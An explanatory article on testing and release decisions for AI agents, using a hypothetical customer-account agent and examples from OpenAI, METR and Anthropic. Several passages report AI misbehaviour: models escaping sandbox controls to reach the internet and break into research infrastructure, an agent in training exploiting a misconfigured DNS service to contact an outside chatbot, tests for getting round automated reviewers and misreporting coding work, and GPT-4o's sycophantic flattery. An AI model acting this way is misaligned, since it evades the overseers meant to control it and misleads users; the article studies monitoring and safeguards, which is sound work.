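If the two graders agree on 99% of runs, kappa is only about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

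Testers can compensate for a known miss rate by doing more runs. If the grader catches 80% of violations, a true violation rate below 1% means a detected rate below 0.8%, and showing that takes 373 clean runs instead of 299.

### Standard errors and what they cover

A standard error estimates how far a score would typically move if the team repeated the test. For a share *p* measured in *n* independent runs, it is

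√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

An agent that completes 80% of 400 requests has a standard error of 2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 76% to 84%. The standard error formula fails when the observed rate is near zero. After three runs without a violation, it gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the agent is certain never to commit one. The account agent's rule avoids this by using the exact bound.

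Repeating a test can mean asking the same questions again or asking new, similar ones. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, applies statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they also depend on which questions were in the set. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

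DeepSWE-preview's results illustrate the gap. In one harness it solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula above gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which is larger because it also includes the random variation from choosing tasks, whereas the repeated runs all used the same tasks. Averaging ten runs would cut the uncertainty about the score on those 500 tasks to about 0.5 points. The uncertainty about the score on similar tasks in general would fall only to about 1.6 points, because repeated runs don't reduce the variation from choosing tasks.

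The account agent's company cares about its customers' requests in general, so if it can do 1,000 runs, testing 1,000 different requests is more useful than testing 100 requests ten times each. A few repeats still help the engineers see whether a failure is occasional or consistent.

Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. These often give narrower confidence intervals but require more assumptions about the data. The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The AI models tested averaged about 83% on each of two puzzle sets, but their answers to any one question were more consistent in the set about tables of data than in the set about logical fallacies.

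With such a model, the account agent's engineers could see whether violations are concentrated in a few kinds of request or occur occasionally across all of them. The release decision is better based on the exact bound, because an auditor can check a count of violations without accepting a statistical model.

### Comparing two versions fairly

When engineers change the agent, they usually want to know whether it has improved. The most efficient way to find out is to run both versions on the same tasks and look at where their results differ, because tasks that both complete don't show which version is better.

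Suppose the old version completes 320 of 400 requests and the new one completes 332 of the same 400. If the team treats these as two separate samples, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of about 2.7, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose the new version alone completes 20 of the requests, the old version alone completes 8, and the results match on the rest. The standard error of the paired difference is about 1.3 points. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

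A small probability like that isn't conclusive if each version ran only once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led by 0.054 on a family of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300. Without repeated runs, nobody could tell whether the lead was stable. The calculation also treats the tasks as independent, but a slow server can affect every task in a run. The engineers should alternate the two versions over the same hours and repeat the comparison on other days.

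Detecting small improvements takes many repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many full runs of a benchmark each system needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level. With a typical run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, each system needs 2 runs to detect an improvement of 5 points, 9 runs for 2 points and 36 runs for 1 point. These figures concern performance on the same tasks, so even 36 runs wouldn't show that the improvement extends to other tasks.

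Official guidance on repeatability and sample size is new and voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. Princeton University researchers responded that accuracy isn't enough and that reliability should be an objective in its own right, citing more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. In July, the International Network based its own document on the NIST draft and added advice for outside evaluators, including running repeated trials and calculating the sample size beforehand.

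The International Network's document mainly covers tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of how they tend to behave and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of agents. The account agent's company can therefore borrow the document's methods but won't find a procedure for its own test. NIST's most recent draft in the series, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers a different kind of study, one that measures how much AI improves people's performance.

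### How many runs a 1% limit needs

The company wants to limit the chance of a false pass to 5%. If an agent's true rate is exactly 1%, it completes *n* independent runs without a violation with probability 0.99 to the power *n*. The smallest *n* that brings this below 5% is 299:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

An agent with a higher true rate is even less likely to pass. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean runs give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on that rate, so a limit of 0.1% would need about 3,000 clean runs, and a limit of one in a million would need about three million.

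The 299-run test needs relatively few runs, but it can stop good agents. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, would still break the rule at least once, and so be stopped, about 45% of the time. The company can reduce these false stops by using more runs and allowing a few violations. Each row of this table gives the same protection against a false pass.

| Violations allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
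|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% | 22% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 98% | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | over 99% | 77% |

If the engineers expect a true rate near 0.2%, 628 runs seem a sensible choice. If they expect 0.5%, they need many more runs or a better agent. They must choose a row before they see any results. A team that starts with 299 runs, sees one violation and then moves to the next row gets a second chance to pass, which the table's figures don't account for.

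The table also assumes independent runs. Suppose the engineers write 30 requests and run each one ten times, and the agent always responds to a given request the same way. The 300 runs then provide only 30 independent observations. With no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 9.5% instead of 1%. An agent that breaks the rule on 1% of all requests would pass such a test about 74% of the time.

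Real agents fall between these extremes. Statisticians approximate the loss with a formula for groups of *m* runs, where ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group:

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With ten runs per request and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same request, 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent runs. The engineers can't estimate the correlation from a test without violations, because every group has the same result. The safe course is to count each request once, and to treat requests that differ only in names and amounts as one group. A shared fault, such as an hour-long outage of the permission service, can also make the results of different requests correlated.

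### Why retries need a plan

Retesting one version until it passes has the same flaw as testing ten versions and submitting the best. An agent whose true rate is exactly 1% passes the 299-run test about 5% of the time, but the chance of at least one pass in ten independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.0495)¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

An engineer who kept testing until 299 runs in a row were clean would almost certainly reach that streak eventually, even with a much worse agent.

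Anyone who saw the complete record of ten tests would put the agent's rate of rule-breaking close to 1%, because it would break the rule in about 30 of 2,990 runs. The International Network therefore recommends keeping the full logs, labelled to show which runs were for debugging and which were final. It also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the method and objectives before they collect any data. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) likewise fixes the success criteria for a proposed set of release gates in advance.

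Retries are sometimes reasonable, since a good agent can fail by bad luck, but the plan has to divide the 5% risk of a false pass among all the tests. If the company allows ten separate tests, each can have at most a 0.5% chance of a false pass, so each needs 528 clean runs instead of 299.

A two-stage test usually needs fewer runs. The engineers first make 368 runs and release the agent if none contains a violation. If one or two do, they make 352 more and release the agent if no more than two of the 720 runs contain a violation. Each stage has at most a 2.5% chance of a false pass, so the overall chance is at most 5%. An agent with a true violation rate of 0.2% passes about 84% of the time and needs about 540 runs on average, compared with 87% and 628 runs for the single-stage test.

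If engineers restart only the crashed tests that were going badly, they are choosing results, even if each crash was real. The test plan should say which faults cancel a run, and someone who hasn't seen the result should decide whether such a fault occurred.

The final test also needs fresh requests. The International Network calls tuning on the final test items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities, and recommends keeping 20–30% of all items unseen until the final run. For a final test of 628 requests, that would mean writing about 2,100 to 3,100 in total. The Network describes this range as a rule of thumb, and the company could write fewer practice requests as long as the final 628 stay unseen.

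### One success or success every time

Repeated attempts also raise the question of what counts as success. Researchers write pass@*k* for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* for the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ.

A vendor whose agent succeeds 70% of the time could truthfully advertise either its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, which is about 97%, or its chance of succeeding all three times, which is about 34%.

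Real tasks differ in difficulty, which brings the two measures closer together. If every task were equally hard, DeepSWE-preview, with its average success rate of 34.4%, would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%. The model solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so a team can't calculate these figures from the average and has to run each task repeatedly.

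The right measure depends on the decision. Tests for a dangerous capability should measure whether the model succeeds at least once, because an attacker needs only one working attack. The same measure suits a programmer who can check several solutions and discard the bad ones. The account agent's customers can't discard an unauthorised refund or make the agent forget a record it has read, so its test should measure whether it stays within its permission every time.

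## Version control of the test, the model and the record

Suppose the account agent breaks the permission rule once in 628 fresh requests. The upper bound on its violation rate is about 0.75%, so the company releases the agent. Two months later, a customer complains that the agent read her sister's records. The investigator must first find out whether the customer dealt with the same agent that passed in November. This is possible only if someone recorded everything that could have affected the result.

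The newsletter writer tairc argues in *Version Drift* that an evaluation tests a whole configuration, and that the model is one part of it. A record for the account agent might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | example-model-2026-09-14, a fixed snapshot; the engineers log the name the provider returns on every run |
| System prompt | Version 12, with the file's hash |
| Tools | Account lookup 3.1, address change 2.0, refund 2.4 |
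| Safeguards | Human approval of refunds above £100 switched on; provider's filters at default |
| Task set | Permission test, version 2: 628 requests never used in training, with the file's hash |
| Harness | Version 4.1, with a clean copy of the database before every run |
| Grader | Log-comparison program 2.3; two reviewers for unclear cases, using guide 1.4 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7 and medium reasoning effort, as in service |
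| Threshold | Upper bound below 1%, so at most 2 violations in 628 runs; release rule version 1 |
| Dates | Plan fixed on 2 November 2026; runs on 9–12 November |
| Attempts and result | First attempt; 3 crashed runs replaced under the written rule; 1 violation |
| Raw outputs | All transcripts, tool calls and database comparisons, in read-only storage for three years |
| Decision | Release, signed by R. Adeyemi, chief risk officer, 13 November 2026 |

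A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file gives a different code, so an auditor can confirm that a prompt is the one the company tested. A company can also publish the hash of a secret test and show the test itself only to an auditor.

The raw outputs matter most when the grader turns out to be wrong. If the log-comparison program ignored record searches, the company can correct the program and grade the stored runs again. Without the outputs, the company would have to repeat the test, and by then the provider may have withdrawn the model.

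The record also helps the company decide how much to retest. tairc distinguishes changes to the model, to its configuration, to the pipeline around it (such as the documents it searches) and to the evaluation itself. Correcting a scoring error may only require recalculating the scores, while a new model may require the full test. If the customer's complaint concerns an agent running version 14 of the system prompt, the company can't resolve it with the November result for version 12.

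### Names that move

The model's entry in the record is the easiest to get wrong, because some model names refer to whichever version is newest. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists changes to the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. An agent that used this name and passed its test on 1 October would have been running on a different model a week later. Google replaces the model behind its "latest" names with each new release, and promises two weeks' notice by email.

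Specifying a version number is safer but doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August, and since 8 October it has automatically redirected requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash. The customer's software keeps working, so engineers don't get an error message that would alert them that their test result is out of date.

A model name without a date can still refer to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that before Claude 4.6, the company's dated names were fixed and its undated names could move. For example, "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. From 4.6 onwards, the names have no dates, and each refers permanently to a single snapshot. For GPT-6 Astra, the list of snapshots that OpenAI showed in September contained only the undated name "gpt-6-astra", so a tester who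 wants to record a date for that model has to use the date of the test.

A model can behave differently even if its weights stay fixed. Anthropic warns that it may change the software around a model, including its safety classifiers and sampling logic, and that this occasionally produces minor differences. On 25 September OpenAI corrected a fault that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If the account agent read photographs of receipts, a test run the day before the correction would have measured a version of the system that is no longer in use.

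Outside testers can often detect such a change without being able to explain it. tairc cites a study in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou found substantial differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on tasks such as mathematics and code generation. They could compare the outputs but couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

The account agent's engineers should therefore choose a name that the provider promises not to repoint, and save a dated copy of that promise. If they have to use a name that may be repointed, they can ask the provider which model it currently refers to. Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes a request that does this for Anthropic's models. The engineers should also record the settings the provider doesn't let them choose. For example, GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, so they would record the temperature as "provider's default".

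### Changing a test without breaking the series

Tests also change, so failure rates from different versions may not be comparable. Suppose the company compares models on a set of 1,000 hard cases chosen to provoke unauthorised actions. The old model fails 8% of version 1. The engineers then rewrite the set, and a new model fails 5% of version 2. If the old model fails only 3% of version 2, the new model is worse on the same cases, even though the drop from 8% to 5% looked like progress.

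| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% | 3% |
| New model | Not yet run | 5% |

The apparent 3-point improvement came from an easier test, which lowered the old model's failure rate by 5 points. The new model is 2 points worse than the old one. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so the company should take it seriously.

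Running the new model on version 1 would fill the empty cell. If it fails 11% there, it is worse than the old model on both versions. If it fails 6%, it is better on version 1 but worse on version 2. Which model is better then depends on the cases, so the engineers need to read them to find out which kinds of request each model handles badly. They can't calculate the missing rate from the old model's drop from 8% to 3%, because the new model's rate might not fall by the same proportion.

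The comparison also has to be fair to the old model. Engineers often build new cases from the old model's failures, which makes almost any replacement with different weaknesses look better. In an extreme example from the GPT-6 Astra system card, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of a fixed set of attacks meant to extract high-risk biological help, and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI expected the older models to do badly because it had designed the prompts to defeat them. Astra may well be much more robust, and half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to make training data. But the size of the gap partly reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts. The account agent's engineers should pick new cases without looking at how any candidate performs on them.

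### What OpenAI retested after the Astra launch

The change log in the Astra card illustrates these problems. On 22 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it updated five of its alignment tests. The tests cover getting round an automated reviewer, getting round warnings, attacking a planted target, misreporting coding work and concealing a broken search tool. OpenAI reran Astra on the updated tests and included GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

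At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the reviewer in 5% of runs on the original test and 7.3% on the updated one. Its rate of attacks on the planted target rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. Some of this may be chance, but the new models' scores in September's appendix and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the original card come from different versions of the test, so they are not directly comparable. Astra made no such attempts on either version, so that finding did not change.

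OpenAI warns that readers shouldn't normally compare scores in one system card with those in an earlier one, because it changes its policies, graders and datasets over time. An older model's name in a comparison table may also refer to a later version than the one OpenAI tested at launch.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI uses an old model as a fixed reference point. It replayed internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and later compared GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar way. GPT-5.6 Sol was flagged for serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of 54,218 tasks in the first comparison and 0.131% of 50,319 in the second. The two sets of tasks therefore seem about equally demanding, so it is reasonable to compare Astra's 0.063% with GPT-6 Sol's 0.083%.

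On 29 September OpenAI added results for "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra in a different harness. Their rate of severe misalignment in simulated workplaces was 0.84%. Astra's rate of unwanted outcomes with the approval policy was 3.0% in the original card, but dots aren't necessarily safer. OpenAI tested them on a harder selection of cases with its own approval policy for dots, and the 0.84% covers only severe misalignment. The same appendix includes a more useful comparison between dots and Astra in its usual coding harness, which found similarly low rates.

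The log does less to preserve old results. OpenAI kept the original figures for the alignment tests and added a note that newer ones exist, but the table of health scores now gives only the corrected values, so a reader can't tell from it how large the error was. When the account agent's company corrects a result, it should add a new entry, mark the old one as superseded and give the reason.

### METR's revised time horizons

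In January 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR made a larger revision to its test of a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model has an even chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute.

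METR remeasured 14 of its 33 models on the new version of its test. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, so no single conversion factor could have turned the old scores into the new ones. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days on the old version to 131 days on the new one, which raised the growth rate from about 4.6-fold to about 6.9-fold a year.

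METR had changed both the tasks and the software, so it ran some models on all four combinations of old and new. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, in minutes.

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised the estimate with both the old and the new software. The new software lowered it on the old tasks and made little difference on the new ones. All four estimates have wide margins of error, but METR's conclusion that the tasks and chance account for most of the revision seems sound. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid criteria for choosing them.

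The revision was still worth making because it made METR's estimates for strong models more precise. METR increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest, which remains a weakness.

METR left several older models out of the comparison, some because their developers had withdrawn them. It had run two others on the new tasks before they became unavailable, but only with the old software. When a provider announces that it will retire the account agent's model, the company should run that model on any new version of the test before then.

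A revision like this can reverse a decision. Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards once the central estimate of a model's time horizon reached three hours. GPT-5 would fall below that limit on the old version of the test and above it on the new one, although neither result would be conclusive because both margins of error include three hours. A threshold therefore has to be tied to a specific version of the test, and someone has to decide whether it still makes sense when the test changes.

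For the account agent, the right response depends on why the scores moved. If version 2 of the test catches record searches that version 1 missed, the higher violation rate is real and the 1% limit should stay. If the rate rose only because version 2 contains more trick requests than customers send, the company should correct the mix of test cases. Either way, it should not raise the limit just to let the current agent keep passing.

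Version numbers don't capture every change. On 3 March METR corrected an error in how it fitted its curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, kept the version number 1.1 after the correction, so two people could quote "Time Horizon 1.1" for the same model and give different figures. But the page has a dated list of changes, keeps the version 1.0 results available and links to the data and analysis code, so a reader can work out what happened.

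### Frozen and rotating tests

Never changing a test would avoid all this and make comparisons simple, but its questions leak into training data and models become too capable for it to measure. METR has warned since May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions try to redirect an agent, because recent models had nearly perfect scores.

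New tests avoid leaks and can include new kinds of attack or customer request. But as METR found, they may differ in difficulty from the tests they replace, and a team that changes everything at once can't tell whether its system has improved.

tairc recommends using both, with a frozen "anchor set" and a changing "challenge set". The account agent's company could keep 400 requests permanently to catch faults that return, and base each release decision on 628 new, unseen ones. Afterwards, a few of the new requests could replace obsolete cases in a new, numbered version of the core.

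Running the previous agent on both sets helps to reveal leaks. Suppose these are the failure rates on hard requests.

| | Frozen core | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Previous agent | 4% | 6% |
| Retrained agent | 1% | 5.5% |

The retrained agent does much worse on the new set than on the core, but this could be because the new set is harder. The previous agent's scores suggest that it is harder, by about 2 points. Compared with those scores, retraining removed three-quarters of the failures on the core but hardly any on the new set. With enough runs to rule out chance, the most likely explanation is that the agent learned the core's cases and little else.

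This arrangement takes more work than a frozen test because someone has to write new requests and run two agents on them. The new requests must also stay private, but a company that rents its model sends every request to the provider when it runs the test. When METR runs its private tasks on open-source models, it uses only providers that agree not to retain the data. The account agent's company should ask for the same terms or treat each private set as usable only once.

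### What to publish and what to withhold

A complete record is useful inside a company, but outsiders usually see only what the developer publishes. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues propose a standard for what developers should include, initially for benchmarks of chemical and biological risks. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society in developing it.

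STREAM asks developers to explain which threat a test concerns and what score would be worrying, and to give an example question. They should state how many questions they used and how they wrote and graded the answers. STREAM also asks them to identify the model version, the active safeguards and the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities. They should report results with a measure of uncertainty and, where possible, a comparison with human performance, and explain what they concluded and what evidence would have changed their minds.

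STREAM's requirements overlap heavily with the account agent's record, but that record is for an investigator inside the company, who needs the logs and the signature. STREAM is for members of the public, who mainly need to judge whether the test could support the developer's conclusion. It concerns the quality of the reporting, so a report can meet the standard and still describe a dangerous model.

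The Astra card shows how much a developer can disclose about a sensitive test. For four biological tests, OpenAI publishes the measure, the score that would indicate Critical capability and the models' results. On one test, predicting how well modified virus shells package genetic material, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI notes that two of Astra's four results come from a version without the usual refusals. The table gives no margins of error, so a reader can't judge from it how confident to be that a score is below the threshold.

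There are strong reasons to withhold the questions themselves. An attacker can use a set of problems about making a pathogen more dangerous to learn which steps experts consider difficult, and may learn how to do them from the answer key. Publishing the questions also exposes the test to contamination. OpenAI similarly keeps some details of its safeguards in an internal report because they could help attackers.

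Secrecy also makes bad tests harder to detect. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because they were public, but nobody outside a company can check questions they have never seen. A developer could also withhold merely embarrassing results by calling them "hazardous".

Most of what STREAM asks for isn't hazardous, however. The number of questions, the grading method, the model version and the margin of error would help very few attackers, so a developer that omits them needs a reason other than security. It can show the dangerous questions to a vetted outside reviewer and publish a hash of them, so that the reviewer can later confirm that the developer didn't swap them. The account agent's company could likewise publish the violation rate, the rule and the grading method, while withholding the exact wording of the requests that tricked the agent into opening a stranger's account.

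## Deciding whether to train, use internally or release

The account agent's company can tell whether a version meets its rule if it has a valid test, a large enough sample and a complete record. It still has to decide what to do with that version. Developers of large models face this decision at least three times: when engineers want to train the model further, when colleagues want to use it in their work, and when customers want access.

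OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into the same three stages. The Japanese news article 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the document in detail. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a safety committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

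| Decision | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on | The account agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training | An isolated research environment | Isolation and monitoring | Practises in the copied account system |
| Allow internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Handles the accounts of staff who volunteer |
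| Release publicly | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Handles customers' accounts |

Alignment here means getting a model to behave as its developer intends, and classifiers are programs that detect dangerous requests or actions.

Each decision needs different evidence because the protections differ. If the account agent broke the permission rule in 5% of training runs, the engineers could keep training it, since no real money moves in the copied system. But if they found a connection between the copied system and the real one, they should stop at once, even if the agent had never broken the rule.

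### Whether to continue training

A release gate isn't enough, because a model can do harm without being released. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got round the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so that model would never have reached a release gate.

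On 28 September OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants to apply the idea earlier, before a frontier run of reinforcement learning starts or continues. A Chinese news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the process:

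1. The training team writes the case. It covers how training will keep the model aligned, how the sandbox (the isolated environment) will contain it, and how monitoring will catch misbehaviour.
2. Another team member writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
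4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company activates a plan for pausing every affected run.

The individual vetoes give reviewers more power than they have under the Preparedness Framework, where the advisory group only recommends. Suppose each of three reviewers would reject half of unsafe runs and a tenth of safe ones. If they judged independently, individual vetoes would stop 87.5% of unsafe runs, while a majority vote would stop 50%. Vetoes would also stop 27% of safe runs, compared with about 3% under a majority vote.

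Real reviewers aren't independent, because they work for the same company and read the same case, so vetoes probably catch fewer unsafe runs than this. The dissent report can help by giving reviewers something to read besides the arguments of people who want to proceed, but its author may have to work with those people afterwards.

OpenAI is much less specific about how good a safety case has to be. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines therefore specify who can stop a run but leave the reviewers to judge when to stop it.

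An incident eight days before the guidelines came out shows why the details of a pause rule matter. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a misconfigured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses, to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

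A rule that pauses training only when an alert goes unanswered wouldn't have helped here, because someone answered within minutes. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that doesn't help while people are still deciding whether to give the order. For a serious alert, it is safer to stop first and investigate afterwards. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now does this when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

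### Whether staff may use the model

OpenAI describes the move to internal use as a major change in risk, because the model leaves its sandbox and can act directly on the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitorability, which is how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay recorded work from Codex, the company's coding tool, to see how the model tends to behave.

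Internal use also produces evidence for the release decision. Before releasing a model, OpenAI reviews the alerts its monitors raised while staff used it. It also arranges for outside evaluators to test its most capable models.

Anthropic has voluntarily added a rule that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Amodei, the company's chief executive, argues that even a short delay prevents the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which each new model immediately starts improving the next. The delay also gives human researchers more time to study the model. Reece agrees that 14 days isn't long but expects the delay to be effective against a runaway loop.

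The 14-day delay is unambiguous, and an auditor with access to the company's usage logs could easily check that it was followed. But the delay doesn't depend on any test result. If researchers found a serious fault on day 10, they would need another rule to keep the model out of capabilities research on day 15. Anthropic could make the delay a gate by requiring a named person to approve the model's use in capabilities research after the researchers report their findings.

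The account agent's company could also start with a small internal trial. Staff who are customers could let the agent handle their own accounts, but they can't consent for anyone else. If the agent opened the record of a volunteer's husband, it would harm someone who never joined the trial. The engineers should therefore give it access only to the volunteers' accounts and log its attempts to open others.

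### Three violations where the rule allows two

Suppose a new version of the account agent breaks the permission rule in 3 of 628 fresh requests, one more than the company's plan allows. The observed rate is only 0.48%, but the upper confidence bound is about 1.23%, so the agent fails. The engineers correctly point out that an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would fail this test more often than not, but they knew that when they chose the sample size. The chief risk officer still can't approve a full release, which leaves four other options.

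| Option | When it makes sense | What the company does next |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access | A person can check the risky action before it happens | Lets the agent draft refunds for approval |
| Add safeguards | A program can recognise and block the violation | Puts a permission check outside the model and tests the whole system again |
| Repair and retest | The failures have a cause that engineers can fix | Retrains the agent and tests it on fresh requests |
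| Cancel | Repairs fail, or cost more than the agent is worth | Drops this version and records why |

The right choice depends on what the agent did in those three runs. If it issued refunds without permission, a person who approves each refund can catch the mistake. If it read strangers' records, human approval of refunds doesn't help, because the agent may read the wrong record while preparing the draft.

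For record searches, the company needs a separate program that refuses to open any account the customer's permission doesn't cover. If this program stopped 90% of violations, the cautious estimate of their rate would fall from 1.23% to about 0.12%. The engineers would still have to run the test again with the program switched on, because all three violations might involve permissions that the company recorded wrongly, and the program would let those through.

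Repair is attractive because the account agent's engineers already have three failures to study, and there is some evidence that it works. OpenAI reports that as its long-running model improved on tests built from its earlier failures, it also behaved more safely in real use. But three failures are a small basis for a repair, so the engineers should look for what the cases have in common and write new requests of the same kind.

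They also need to change something before they retest, since rerunning the same version would only give it another chance to pass by luck.

If all three violations were refunds, the chief risk officer could let the agent draft refunds while the engineers work on a repair. If even one was a record search, no customer should use this version until the separate permission check is in place and the whole system has passed. Cancelling after one narrow failure would be premature, but it would make more sense if a second repair also failed, or if the agent stopped breaking the rule only by refusing most requests.

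### GPT-4o and a doubt that no rule covered

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Results on the standard tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so their doubts didn't count as a failed test. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

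The users' approval was weak evidence because people often enjoy flattery. A trial that measures which version people prefer can reward the fault the testers noticed. OpenAI later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and other measurements look good.

OpenAI could reverse the update fairly easily after release because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers, but it couldn't undo the advice people had already received. The account agent's company would have the same problem with a stranger's record, so it has more reason to listen to a tester's doubts than a company whose mistakes are easy to correct.

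### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra

More than a year later, in June 2026, the Trump administration cited security concerns in asking OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). A developer can therefore limit a release at the request of someone outside the company, as well as when a model crosses the developer's own threshold.

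On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

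OpenAI thus acted before it had proof that the model had crossed the threshold. That is right for a dangerous capability, because waiting for proof would have meant developing the model under weaker controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

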